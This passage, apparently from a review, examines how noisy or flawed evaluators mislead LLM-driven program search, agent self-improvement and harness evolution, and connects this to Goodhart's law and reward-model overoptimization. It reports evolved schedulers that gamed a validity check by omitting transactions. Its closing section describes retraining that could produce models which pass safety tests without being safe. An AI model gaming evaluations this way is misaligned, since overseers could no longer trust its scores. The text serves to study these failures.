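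A plain audit is more direct than SIREN for someone who has already settled on one instruction. SIREN is designed for when the same unused items must be used both to choose among the shortlisted candidates and to estimate the result, which the audit doesn't cover. In simulations with nearly tied candidates, SIREN's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time, but coverage fell to 90% for a version that always chose the top scorer.

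## Program search with language models

Language models can rewrite programs as well as instructions. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) at IBM Research trace this kind of search to FunSearch, which found new mathematical constructions, and AlphaEvolve, which extended the idea to algorithms and hardware kernels. Such systems repeat one cycle:

1. The search picks one or more earlier programs, usually favouring high scorers.
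2. A language model reads their code and writes a changed version.
3. An evaluator runs the new program, checks that its output is valid and computes a score.
4. The search stores the program with its score.

How much of a high score is due to luck depends on the evaluator. Suppose the task is to fit a given number of circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The evaluator checks that no circles overlap and adds the radii, so it gives the same arrangement the same score every time. The highest-scoring of 10,000 arrangements is therefore really the best of them by that measure. The search may have been lucky to find it, but its score has no error, so anyone who uses the arrangement will get the sum that was reported.

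Other evaluators are noisy. They may test a scheduler on a randomly drawn workload, or the program being tested may call a language model that samples its answers. The highest of many such scores is partly due to luck. A fixed set of test inputs gives the same score every time, but the winning program may just happen to suit those inputs. As with merged models, only new inputs can reveal this.

### Pipelines scored on 25 problems

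McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, evolved programs with a very noisy evaluator. Each candidate was a pipeline of language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. One model wrote code, an executor ran it against tests, and another model tried to repair the code if it failed. The search could change the models, their prompts and sampling temperatures, the number of repair attempts, and whether an extra model analysed the error before the repair.

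The population had 20 pipelines. In each generation, the program scored every pipeline once on the same 25 problems from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python exercises, and then moved to a different 25. Solving one extra problem by luck therefore raised a pipeline's score by 4 percentage points. The best evolved pipeline solved an average of 98.2 of the 164 problems over five runs, with a standard deviation of 3.4. If that variation is spread evenly over the problems, sampling alone gives a score on 25 problems a standard deviation of about 5 points. The highest-scoring of 20 equally good pipelines would then score about 10 points above its true accuracy.

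Three searches ran to completion. The search scores below leave out a small penalty for complexity.

| Search | Highest search score | Full benchmark, average of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random subsets | 22 of 25 (88%) | 57.2% |
| Subsets balanced by difficulty | 21 of 25 (84%) | 59.9% |
| Balanced subsets, no random sampling | 18 of 25 (72%) | 54.8% |

The search with the highest score did not produce the best validated pipeline. However, the two leading scores differ by only one problem and come from different sets of 25, so they are not a sound basis for comparing searches. The gap between the two percentage columns is more informative, and it is too large to be explained by lucky answers within one generation. The highest score of a whole run also tends to come from a generation with easy problems. Differences in problem difficulty and sampling together make accuracy on 25 random problems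 vary by about 10 points.

McAndrews reports a smaller inflation of 5% to 7%, based on a different comparison. The best evolved pipeline scored 106 in a single run on all 164 problems but averaged 98.2 over five runs. Two hand-built pipelines fell from 101 to 93.6 and from 99 to 94.0. McAndrews attributes such drops to evolution selecting lucky candidates, but a single model with no pipeline also fell, from 82 to 76.6. Without selection, a single run should be too low as often as it is too high. All four were too high, by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations, so something besides the evolutionary search probably contributed, such as selection during the manual experiments or a change in conditions between runs.

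The evolved winner's lead of 4.2 problems over the best hand-built pipeline is also uncertain. McAndrews describes it as one standard deviation and not significant, but that compares the lead with the variation between single runs, and both scores are averages of five runs. The standard error of their difference is about 1.9 problems, so the lead is 2.2 standard errors. However, the evolved winner was also the best of three searches on the same validation, which makes its lead look more convincing than it is.

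McAndrews recommends averaging three to five runs per candidate or switching off random sampling during the search. Five runs would reduce the sampling error on 25 problems from about 5 points to 2.4, but would take five times as much compute. Switching off sampling takes no extra compute, but the search that did so produced the weakest pipeline. Its final test used random sampling again, so the pipeline was selected under different conditions from those in the test, and each score in the search still depended on only 25 problems.

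### One search run or forty

Even with an exact evaluator, luck affects which programs a run finds, so researchers comparing search methods must account for variation between runs. Oved and colleagues measured this variation for three strategies, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve. They ran each strategy with the same language model on five tasks, using 40 independently seeded searches of 200 iterations each.

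From these logs they calculated what someone could expect from fewer searches. Sort the best scores of the n = 40 searches from lowest to highest, M₁ to M₄₀. The expected best of k randomly chosen searches is

Σ Mᵢ · C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the sum runs from i = k to n. Each fraction is the chance that search i is the best of the k. With k = 1, the formula gives the average of all 40 searches. With k = 40, it gives the single highest score.

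The table shows three tasks with deterministic evaluators. The Cloudcast task is to plan cheap ways to broadcast data, the PRISM task is to schedule language models on servers, and the Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Cloudcast scores are in thousandths and Heilbronn scores are in hundredths.

| Strategy | Cloudcast, average search | Cloudcast, best of 40 | PRISM, average search | PRISM, best of 40 | Heilbronn, average search | Heilbronn, best of 40 |
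|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 | 26.254 | 26.256 | 2.955 | 3.523 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 | 26.240 | 26.256 | 2.931 | 3.388 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 | 26.285 | 26.788 | 3.039 | 3.498 |

On Cloudcast, EvoX ranks last when each method runs a single search and first when the best of forty searches counts. Its scores vary widely between searches, with a low average but a very good best score, whereas AdaEvolve scores about the same every time. If the scores were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about 0.29 for EvoX and 0.04 for AdaEvolve, and EvoX would beat AdaEvolve in about one in seven comparisons of single searches.

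This luck affects the comparison of methods rather than the choice of programs. The EvoX program that scored 1.82 really has that score, and someone who needs a broadcast plan for those test cases should use it. The winner's curse affects claims about the strategy, because someone who reads that EvoX reached 1.82 and runs it once should expect 1.19. Papers in this field usually report one to three runs, according to Oved and colleagues, so a published ranking of methods can depend on which method had a lucky run.

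Even forty searches don't fully settle the ranking. The last column for each task depends only on each strategy's luckiest search, so another forty might put a different strategy first. Oved and colleagues estimate how often a smaller budget gives the wrong order by resampling their runs, but they define the right order as the one at the full budget, so the estimated error at that budget is necessarily zero. The averages over 40 searches are more dependable, but they measure a strategy's typical result rather than its best.

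The best way to divide a fixed number of proposals also varied. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, EvoX did best with 4 searches of 196 iterations each, and OpenEvolve with 36 searches of 22. These optima were chosen from a grid of estimates, and some make little practical difference. On PRISM, for example, EvoX's average search was only 0.002 below its best.

### The schedule that left out 99 transactions

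In the fifth task, a program must order database transactions to minimize the makespan, the time when the last one finishes. The score is 10⁶/(1 + makespan). The evaluator draws random workloads, so Oved and colleagues rescored the best program from each search to remove the luck of a single draw.

The best AdaEvolve program scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result. It did so by scheduling only one transaction from each of three 100-transaction workloads, with a makespan of 46 over the three. The evaluator accepted these schedules because its validity check only tested whether each schedule was a rearrangement of the transactions it contained, so a schedule with one transaction always passed.

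A schedule with one transaction is fast on any workload, so the program would score well again, even with larger samples or new workloads. The score accurately measures the schedule's speed but doesn't reflect that transactions are missing. This is a flaw in the evaluator, not noise, and fixing it requires a check that every transaction appears in the schedule.

Two of AdaEvolve's 40 searches found the flaw. The chance of finding it rose from 5% with one search to 15% with three and 76% with twenty. A team that ran the usual one to three searches would probably have missed it and reported an ordinary score.

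OpenEvolve's best program exploited the same gap less conspicuously. It left out about 45 transactions from one workload and completed the other two. It scored 4,973, only 13% more than EvoX's best program, which scheduled every transaction and scored 4,386. A gain of that size looks like the result of a better scheduler, so the score alone would be unlikely to raise suspicion.

The exploit also inflates AdaEvolve's mean over 40 searches, which was 4,766, compared with 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. If both exploiting searches scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last. Oved and colleagues left these programs in their rankings to keep the results comparable with earlier work, which used the same evaluator.

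### Testing coding agents in stages

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code. Testing one on a benchmark is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to run fewer tests on poor agents. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search (DGM) in which agents edit their own source code while the language model stays fixed. DGM keeps every agent that can still edit code, and is more likely to choose parents with high scores and few children.

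On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks from Python projects, DGM first tests each agent on 10 tasks. If the agent can still edit code, DGM tests it on 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the top two, DGM tests it on another 140. Zhang, Hu and colleagues chose the 40% threshold after looking at the noise in preliminary runs.

Later stages reduce the bias from early luck but don't remove it, because the final score covers all 200 tasks, including the 60 that qualified the agent. If the agent's score on those 60 was 10 points too high, its full score is still 3 points too high on average. The 140 new tasks alone would give an estimate free of that selection bias.

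On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the first stage was the main filter. An agent had to solve more than 4 of 10 tasks before it was tested on 50. If the ten tasks are random, an agent that can solve 30% of all tasks passes 15% of the time, and one that can solve 50% fails 38% of the time. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks, up from 14.0% for the starting agent, a gain of 24 points. On the full benchmark, it solved 30.7%, up from 14.2%, a gain of 16.5 points. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, so the 50 tasks don't seem to have been easier. The 7-point difference between the best agent's two scores is only slightly more than one standard error for 50 tasks, but it is in the direction expected from the winner's curse.

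The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) uses the smallest possible stages, testing one agent on one task at a time (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025). To choose the next agent to test, it draws a plausible success rate for each agent from a probability distribution based on its passes and failures, then picks the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few tests has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets tested again even after a poor start. An agent with a lucky start gets more tests, which tend to correct its score, but one with an unlucky start gets fewer and may stay underrated.

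HGM chooses parents in the same way but adds the passes and failures of all an agent's descendants to its own. This is meant to identify agents whose descendants improve. Pooling the results also makes the estimate less noisy, because one lucky agent has less influence on it. Under HGM's rule for adding agents, 800 tests allow for about 55 agents, or about 15 tests each.

At the end, HGM calculates a success rate that each agent very probably exceeds, the first percentile of its distribution. It returns the agent for which this rate is highest, rather than the one with the highest average. An agent that has passed all of 5 tests gets 46%, and one that has passed 45 of 60 gets about 60%, so HGM chooses the better-tested agent. This guards against the advantage that small samples give to lucky candidates.

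On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, HGM's final agent solved 56.7% and DGM's solved 53.3%. This two-task gap is not evidence that HGM's agent is better, but HGM used only 517 processor hours, compared with 1,231 for DGM. In a larger search on all 500 tasks, HGM raised the success rate from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the final agent from this larger search solved 40.1% and the starting agent solved 34.8%. The gain was about 8 points on the tasks used for selection and 5 on the new ones, although the two sets also differ in difficulty.

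A later comparison found much less transfer. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) ran DGM, HGM and their own method, ELITE, three times each with the same language model. ELITE reads the code of several variants and combines changes that seem compatible. It checks only that the result runs and never scores candidates on tasks. The table gives average gains in percentage points.

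| Method | 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | +26.7 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| HGM | +28.3 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| ELITE | +25.6 | +9.3 | +5.3 |

DGM and HGM selected agents on the 60 tasks in the first column and gained almost nothing on the other two benchmarks. As with the merged checkpoints, their gains on the 60 tasks could come from luck or from real improvements that suit only one benchmark. ELITE gained nearly as much on those tasks without using results from them, so gains of this size don't require lucky selection. With a second language model, HGM did improve on the other two benchmarks, by 6 and 8 points in a single run.

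### Harness evolution on unseen tasks

An agent's harness is the code around its language model, including its prompts, tools, memory and control logic. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) criticize studies of evolved harnesses for reporting results on the same tasks that guided the search, and for not comparing those results with giving the original agent more attempts.

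They tested both points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, using three language models and a budget of five rounds or attempts. When the search had access to test results, the evolved harness raised average accuracy from 67.6% to 69.7%. Giving the original agent five attempts and keeping any that passed the tests reached 82.0%. That comparison is fair if the goal is to solve these tasks and the tests are available, but less so if the harness is meant for future tasks, where there may be no tests to pick out the successful attempt. Without test results, five attempts reached 72.3% when the model chose among its own answers. The evolved harness reached 67.4%, slightly below the starting agent's 68.2%.

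To see whether the harness would help on future tasks, Wang, Zhu and colleagues evolved it on 45 tasks, chose the best version on another 10 and tested it on the remaining 34. Average accuracy was 63.2% both before and after the search. They conclude that the search had overfitted its training tasks, but the result is also compatible with a small real gain. If the agents' results vary from run to run as much as those of the pipelines that McAndrews tested, the average change has a standard error of about 2.6 points, more than the 2.1 points gained when search and test used the same tasks. Choosing a version on 10 tasks is also close to random, because one task changes the score by 10 points. *TransHarness* (2026) reports a similar problem with another method, Meta-Harness, which improved performance on the tasks used for evolution but reduced it on a separate coding benchmark.

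Wang, Zhu and colleagues found large gains in long games when the search revised the harness for one game at a time. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games, this raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra, compared with refining the play under a fixed harness for the same number of actions. On five strategy and simulation games from another benchmark, the gains were 6.4 and 3.9 points, respectively. A harness built for one game doesn't have to work on others, so it doesn't need to be tested on new tasks. Both methods were judged by their best score during the run. If a game plays out the same way each time, repeating the same actions will reproduce that score. If it has random events, a method that makes more attempts or more varied ones also has more chances of a lucky result.

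## What noise implies for selection on measured proxies

Some evaluator errors, such as the luck of drawing 25 easy problems, change with every measurement, while others, such as a validity check's failure to notice missing transactions, stay the same. Both can get a candidate selected, but they affect later generations differently.

### The breeder's equation

Breeders write their equation for the effect of selection as

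R = h²S.

The selection differential, S, is the amount by which the chosen parents' measured average exceeds the population average. The response, R, is the amount by which their offspring's average exceeds that same population average. The heritability, h², is the share of the measured variation that parents pass on. Suppose a farmer breeds only from sheep whose fleeces weigh 1 kilogram more than the flock average. If the heritability is 0.4, their lambs should grow fleeces about 0.4 kilograms heavier than that average. The other 0.6 kilograms came from causes that lambs don't inherit, such as better grazing or a misread scale.

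If a search copies its winners exactly and the scores contain only fresh error, h² is the reliability of the scores. Mutation changes quality by an average of μ, so the population average changes by h²S + μ. In the earlier example with 100 candidates, the winner had a measured lead of 3.5 points and a real lead of 1.8. If mutations lower quality by 2 points on average, the winner's children will average 0.2 points below the population it came from. Progress then depends on finding the good children among them.

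### Errors that children inherit

Split a candidate's measured score into three parts,

m = q + b + ε,

where q is true quality, b is repeatable error, like the frozen noise on bit strings, and ε is fresh error. Let the three parts be independent and normal, with standard deviations of 1, 0.5 and 1 point. The best of 100 candidates then has a measured lead of about 3.8 points, of which 1.7 are real, 0.4 are repeatable error and 1.7 are fresh error.

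Scoring the winner again with the same evaluator removes the fresh error on average, leaving a lead of 2.1 points. The repeatable error still accounts for 0.4 of those points, and detecting it requires a different evaluator without the same flaw.

Repeatable error can also accumulate over generations. If children inherit both true quality q and repeatable error b, and mutation restores the same variation each time without changing the averages, ten generations will raise q by 17 points and b by 4. Fresh error adds only 1.7 points to the last winner's score, because it is redrawn each generation. Good changes may also become rare while flaws in the scoring remain easy to exploit. If the standard deviation of q falls to 0.25 points, b grows four times as fast as q. Removing the fresh error doesn't help with this, because it speeds up both in the same proportion.

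Not every repeatable error is heritable. On the bit strings with randomly planted false peaks, each inflated score belonged to a single string, and a mutated child usually lost it. A candidate that exploits a general flaw in the evaluator, as the schedulers that left out transactions did, can pass the exploit to its children if mutation leaves the relevant code intact.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that repeatable error, with no random noise, can also make true quality fall steadily. A program's true score is the number of test inputs for which it eventually outputs 1, but the evaluator stops each run after a fixed number of steps. In the proof, a sequence of k accepted updates raises the measured score from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k. This would happen, for example, if each update made the program fast enough to output 1 within the limit on one input where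 it had been too slow, and stopped it from ever outputting 1 on another such input. Repeating the evaluation with the same step limit would reproduce every measured gain. The paper recommends occasionally evaluating with a longer limit, which would show the loss.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone selects on in place of the real goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can stop being a good measure when it is used like this.

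Regressional Goodhart is the winner's curse applied to proxies, since selecting for a high proxy value also selects for high error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person is unlikely to be the best player.

In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches candidates so unusual that the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so it may predict damage well on ordinary days but badly in a storm. The scheduling exploit fits this description, since a shorter finishing time meant a better schedule only among schedules that included every transaction.

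Causal Goodhart results from changing the proxy, or something linked to it, instead of only selecting on it. For example, a teacher who raises students' recorded grades doesn't increase what they have learned. In adversarial Goodhart, other agents with their own goals respond to the measure. The standard example, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

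This classification doesn't distinguish error that changes between evaluations from error that repeats. A candidate's score can be too high because of luck in one evaluation or because of a permanent quirk of the test, and both count as regressional if the error is unrelated to quality. Re-evaluating the candidate helps only with the first kind of error.

According to Manheim and Garrabrant, every imperfect measure is subject to the regressional effect. *Embedded Agency* still describes it as the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to handle, because shrinkage corrects the expected value. It describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate, because the relationship between the measure and the goal may change sharply outside the observed range.

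### When harder selection still helps

When error is independent and normally distributed, stronger selection always raises expected true quality, because a candidate's expected real lead over the average is a fixed share of its measured lead. If true quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1 point, the expected real lead is 1.8 points for the best of 100 candidates, 2.3 for the best of 1,000 and 3.4 for the best of a million. The overstatement grows by the same amounts, but a higher score still means a better candidate on average.

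The scores do become less informative near the top. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the correlation between proxy and goal among the top fraction α of candidates is approximately

1 / (ε√(2 ln(1/α)))

when α is very small, where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. It approaches zero, but extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this outcome benign, because the goal keeps rising even as the correlation disappears.

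They also drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, with both still normal. Among candidates that score above a high threshold m, the average value of the goal is then about

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance. If a is larger than b, a + c is always positive, so harder selection on the proxy still helps. If b is larger, a strong negative covariance can make the slope of the goal on the proxy negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point on the proxy goes with an average loss of a quarter of a point in the goal. But such a proxy is negatively correlated with the goal from the start, so a modest sample of candidates with known quality would reveal the problem.

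### Heavy-tailed errors

The result changes when very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose true quality lies between 0 and 1, and a candidate must score at least m to be selected. A candidate of quality 1 needs an error of at least m − 1, while one of quality 0 needs at least m. The table shows the better candidate's probability of reaching m divided by the worse candidate's.

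| Score needed | Normal error, standard deviation 1 | Exponential error, mean 1 | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 43 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

With normal error, higher scores are stronger evidence of quality, because the extra point of error that a bad candidate needs to reach the same score becomes less and less likely. With exponential error, the strength of the evidence stays the same above a score of 1. With power-law error, where the chance of an error above x is proportional to x to the power −2.5, the evidence weakens as scores rise, because an error of 10 isn't much rarer than an error of 9.

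El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove how selecting on a proxy affects the average goal value when goal values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under exponential error, the average rises as selection becomes stricter, then levels off. Under power-law error, it rises at first, then falls sharply and returns to the average of unselected candidates. As a rough guide for power-law error, they calculate that even with a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, selecting less than the top 49% can be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

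The reliability of a noisy proxy under selection depends on the tails of both the goal and the noise. If both follow power laws and the goal has the thicker tail, the highest scores mostly belong to excellent candidates, and the proxy becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter.

Selection can do worse than no selection when the error depends on the goal. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, the goal is always positive, and large errors occur mainly when it is small. The average goal among candidates that score above a high threshold m is then proportional to m^(1−b), where a larger b means a thinner tail of errors. As m rises, this average falls toward zero, the worst possible value. It falls faster when the tail is thinner, because large errors are then rarer and a candidate needs an even lower goal to produce one. Doubling m divides the average by 4 when b is 3 and by 16 when b is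 5.

On a test of many independent questions, the sampling error in a fixed candidate's accuracy is close to normal, and the score can't leave the range from 0 to 100%, so the error doesn't follow a power law. Heavy tails are more likely to come from rare candidates that exploit the evaluator. One example is the scheduling program that scored more than four times any earlier result, where the error was far larger than the ordinary differences between programs.

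El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose suggestions gradually change the user's preferences. The proxy underestimated how strongly the suggestions would influence the user. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, proxy and goal had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the setting with the best proxy score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the real goal, while the best setting scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider this simple simulation compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a high overall correlation doesn't guarantee that the setting with the best proxy score will do well on the real goal.

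### Reward models that stop being useful

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found the same rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then optimize a language model to score highly on it. The researchers studied how far this optimization can go before it does harm. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences.

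In one method, the language model writes n answers and the program picks the one with the highest proxy score. As n grew, the gold score of the chosen answers first rose and then fell. It closely followed

d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of a standard measure of how far selection has moved the answers from the original model's, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it up to n = 60,000. The formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting level at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning against the proxy also raised and then lowered the gold score, though along a different curve.

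Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal error can't explain the fall in gold score, since the expected gold score would then always rise with the proxy score. The same is approximately true of errors that stay within a narrow range. So either the errors have a different distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect is involved. Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to be the main cause. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

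A reward model gives an answer the same score every time, so scoring the winning answer again would not reveal the error. More training data and larger proxy models reduced the problem. The experiment measures only the disagreement between two reward models, not any difference between the gold model and what people want.

### Evaluators that make the same mistake twice

A common safeguard is to split the data, choose a candidate with one half and evaluate it with the other. This works if the evaluation is right on average. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that the safeguard can fail if the evaluation relies on a model that predicts what would have happened under different decisions.

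Suppose a study gives people between one and four weeks of training, and the benefit grows by a fixed amount each week until the fourth, then stops growing. A linear model fits the data well. A program that optimizes against this model will recommend ten weeks, because the model predicts a large benefit there. A second linear model trained on the other half of the data gives nearly the same line, so it also predicts a large benefit at ten weeks. High accuracy on held-out people doesn't show that this prediction is right, because none of them received ten weeks of training.

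Bastani and colleagues show that flexible models can fail in the same way. These models avoid overfitting by pulling predictions towards a default value where data are sparse, and two models trained on separate halves of the data can share this bias. They prove by example that false gains can be arbitrarily large even when the model is accurate on held-out data, the original treatments were random, the model family contains the truth and the analysis uses separate halves of the data.

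Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, with data designed so that no assignment could beat a random one. Standard model-based evaluation still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%, similar to the 22% to 75% in published studies of such programs. This doesn't show that the published gains are false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the teams involved developed estimates that don't depend on such a model, to establish the gains rigorously.

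### Losing quality while every step reports a gain

Quality can also decline when the evaluator is unbiased. Hu and Tang prove this for greedy acceptance in the simplest case, in which every proposed change is equally harmful and the program draws a new selection set in each generation. The log then records every accepted change as a gain, although each one lowers quality. The expected loss per generation is the harm from one change times the chance that noise causes it to be accepted.

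Suppose each change lowers accuracy by 2 points, the program tests one change per generation, and the difference between the old and new results has a variance of 0.1 per item. The averages over 20 generations are as follows.

| Selection items | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of acceptance | Reported gain per accepted change | Sum of reported gains | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
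| 16 | 8 points | 40% | 5.7 | +46 | −16 |
| 64 | 4 points | 31% | 2.6 | +16 | −12 |
| 256 | 2 points | 16% | 1.1 | +3 | −6 |

With 64 items, the program accepts about six changes and reports a total gain of 16 points, but actually loses 12. Testing more candidates increases the loss, because none of them is a real improvement and each is another chance to score well by luck. If the program picks the best of four changes, and half of the error variance is common to all four, the chance of acceptance rises from 31% to 60% and the loss doubles to 24 points.

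The decline is visible in the incumbent's scores, which the program measures again on new items in each generation and which are right on average. In the 64-item case, these scores would fall by about 12 points over time, though a single score would have a standard error of about 6 points. A log of only the gains from accepted changes would not show the decline.

This proof doesn't apply if the program reuses its selection set, because the incumbent's lucky score then blocks many later changes. An accepted change can still do harm. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) describes one such change in a search that revised a programming agent's workflow. The old workflow stopped at the first program the computer could parse. The new one asked the model to consider, before stopping, whether its program would pass the first example. This plausible change raised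 the validation score but lowered performance on held-out problems.

In *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, Li (2026) observed a decline in true score over a whole search. A language model repeatedly edited a program that plans a tour of 60 cities, and a new version replaced the old one if it scored better on the same randomly drawn maps. The starting program had a true score of 1, and higher scores meant shorter tours. After 150 steps, the average true score was 0.938 when each comparison used one map, and 0.992, 1.012 and 1.068 with 4, 16 and 64 maps. The standard errors were 0.012 to 0.018, so only the first and last results clearly differ from the starting score.

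Repeated editing without selection led to an average of 0.852, so selecting on one map prevented more than half of the damage. But a much simpler search did better with the same number of evaluations. It created 300 versions directly from the starting program, scored each on one map and kept the best, which had an average true score of 1.010. That version had gone through only one round of editing, so the damage could not accumulate.

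### Noise as weaker selection

Li's theory explains why the tour programs settled at different levels. Suppose that mutation turns program A into program B as often as B into A, and that B is truly better. If both receive new scores each time they compete, B wins with probability a, which is above one half. In the long run, the search spends a/(1 − a) times as long at B as at A. It would never return to A if there were no noise, and would spend equal time at both if the noise were extremely strong.

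For one particular noise distribution, the ratio is exactly e^(βΔ), where Δ is the difference in true quality and β is the strength of selection. When the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and Δ is small, β is about 1.13/σ, so using four times as many test items doubles β. The title's comparison with temperature comes from physics, where a hotter system spreads more evenly over states of low and high energy.

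This predicts a level of average quality at which the harm from mutation balances the benefit of selection. If mutation without selection would produce programs whose quality is normally distributed with mean μ₀ and variance s₀², the long-run average under selection is μ₀ + βs₀². A search that starts above this level will decline towards it. The derivation assumes that, without selection, mutation would move between any two programs equally often in each direction, which may not hold when a language model makes the mutations.

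Li tested the theory by recording each prediction before running the search. For each setting, a language model edited programs without selection, and Li used the spread in the edited programs' true quality to predict the result of selection. The main task was bin packing, in which a program chooses a container for each new item. In six of the seven bin-packing and tour settings, larger test batches led to better programs. This supports the idea that noise weakens selection, but Li treats it only as a sanity check because it would follow from any sensible theory.

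The numerical predictions mostly failed. On bin packing, searches achieved 62% to 88% of the predicted gain when the model edited the existing program, and 109% to 119% when it wrote a new one. In a planned test on another task, evolving prompts for counting letters, the predictions were too low. With four questions per comparison, the predicted accuracies in two settings were 47% and 67%, but the searches reached 76% and 78%. The measured accuracies came from a single stored evaluation of each prompt, so part of the excess may be luck. Li also found afterwards that in one setting the unselected prompts had been getting worse during the calibration, which may have made the prediction too low.

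Li also compared twelve programs of equal true quality, six from earlier searches and six from editing without selection. When searches continued from them, the previously selected programs had lost 0.0019 points after 100 to 150 steps, and the others only 0.0003. The difference was smaller after 300 steps, and it depended on a few of the twelve programs. If this result holds up, a program's current quality isn't enough to predict the quality of its descendants, although the breeder's equation assumes it is.

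### Two readings for AI development

If evaluator noise weakens selection, it should weaken it for every trait that affects the score, including traits the developers don't want. Li doesn't discuss safety, so applying the result to unwanted traits is an inference. Suppose some models have an unwanted habit that raises their score by 0.1 points, and each evaluation has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. A model with the habit beats an otherwise equal model 53% of the time. If models compete in random pairs and a copy of each winner replaces the loser, the habit takes about 40 rounds to spread from 10% of a large population to half, compared with three rounds if scores were exact.

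Noise therefore delays the spread of the habit but doesn't prevent it, and it equally delays a useful trait with the same effect on the score. In a small population, random copying may eliminate or spread either trait before selection has much effect. A deliberately noisy test would therefore be a poor safety measure. It would also weaken selection against unsafe behaviour that lowers the score.

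The other reading concerns the test's repeatable errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue that testing algorithms on fixed data is very insufficient, because an algorithm may change its environment once people use it. They conclude that a correlation between a measure and a goal is not a strong argument that maximizing the measure is safe. Their argument is about algorithms in general, but applied to a fixed safety test, it suggests that repeated selection could favour models that pass without being safe.

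A simple example shows when this would happen. Suppose developers retrain a model until it passes a safety test. Each retraining has a 5% chance of producing a safe model that passes and a 10% chance of producing an unsafe one that always passes. Otherwise the model fails and they try again. Two thirds of the models that eventually pass will be unsafe, and repeating the same test won't change that. If retraining instead has a 50% chance of producing a safe model that passes, only one in six of the models that pass will be unsafe. The risk depends on whether training more easily produces safe models or ones that get around the test, and developers can't tell which from the test.

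Authors disagree about how avoidable such failures are. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* argues that regressional and extremal failures are mistakes of excessive optimization, which people should be able to avoid because they already know what to worry about. Manheim and Garrabrant consider Goodhart effects especially critical for AI because AI increases the power available to optimize a proxy. Gao and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which the models in their experiments were too weak to do.

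One possible response is to renew the proxy as selection proceeds. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of training a new reward model on fresh human feedback at each of k stages of reinforcement learning. If the fitted constants stay the same and the distances moved in each stage add up, the final gold score rises by an amount proportional to ln k. They did not test this prediction. Renewing the proxy would reduce the extremal losses but not the regressional ones. By analogy, developers could replace a safety test between rounds of training, though this would help only if the new test didn't share the old one's flaws.
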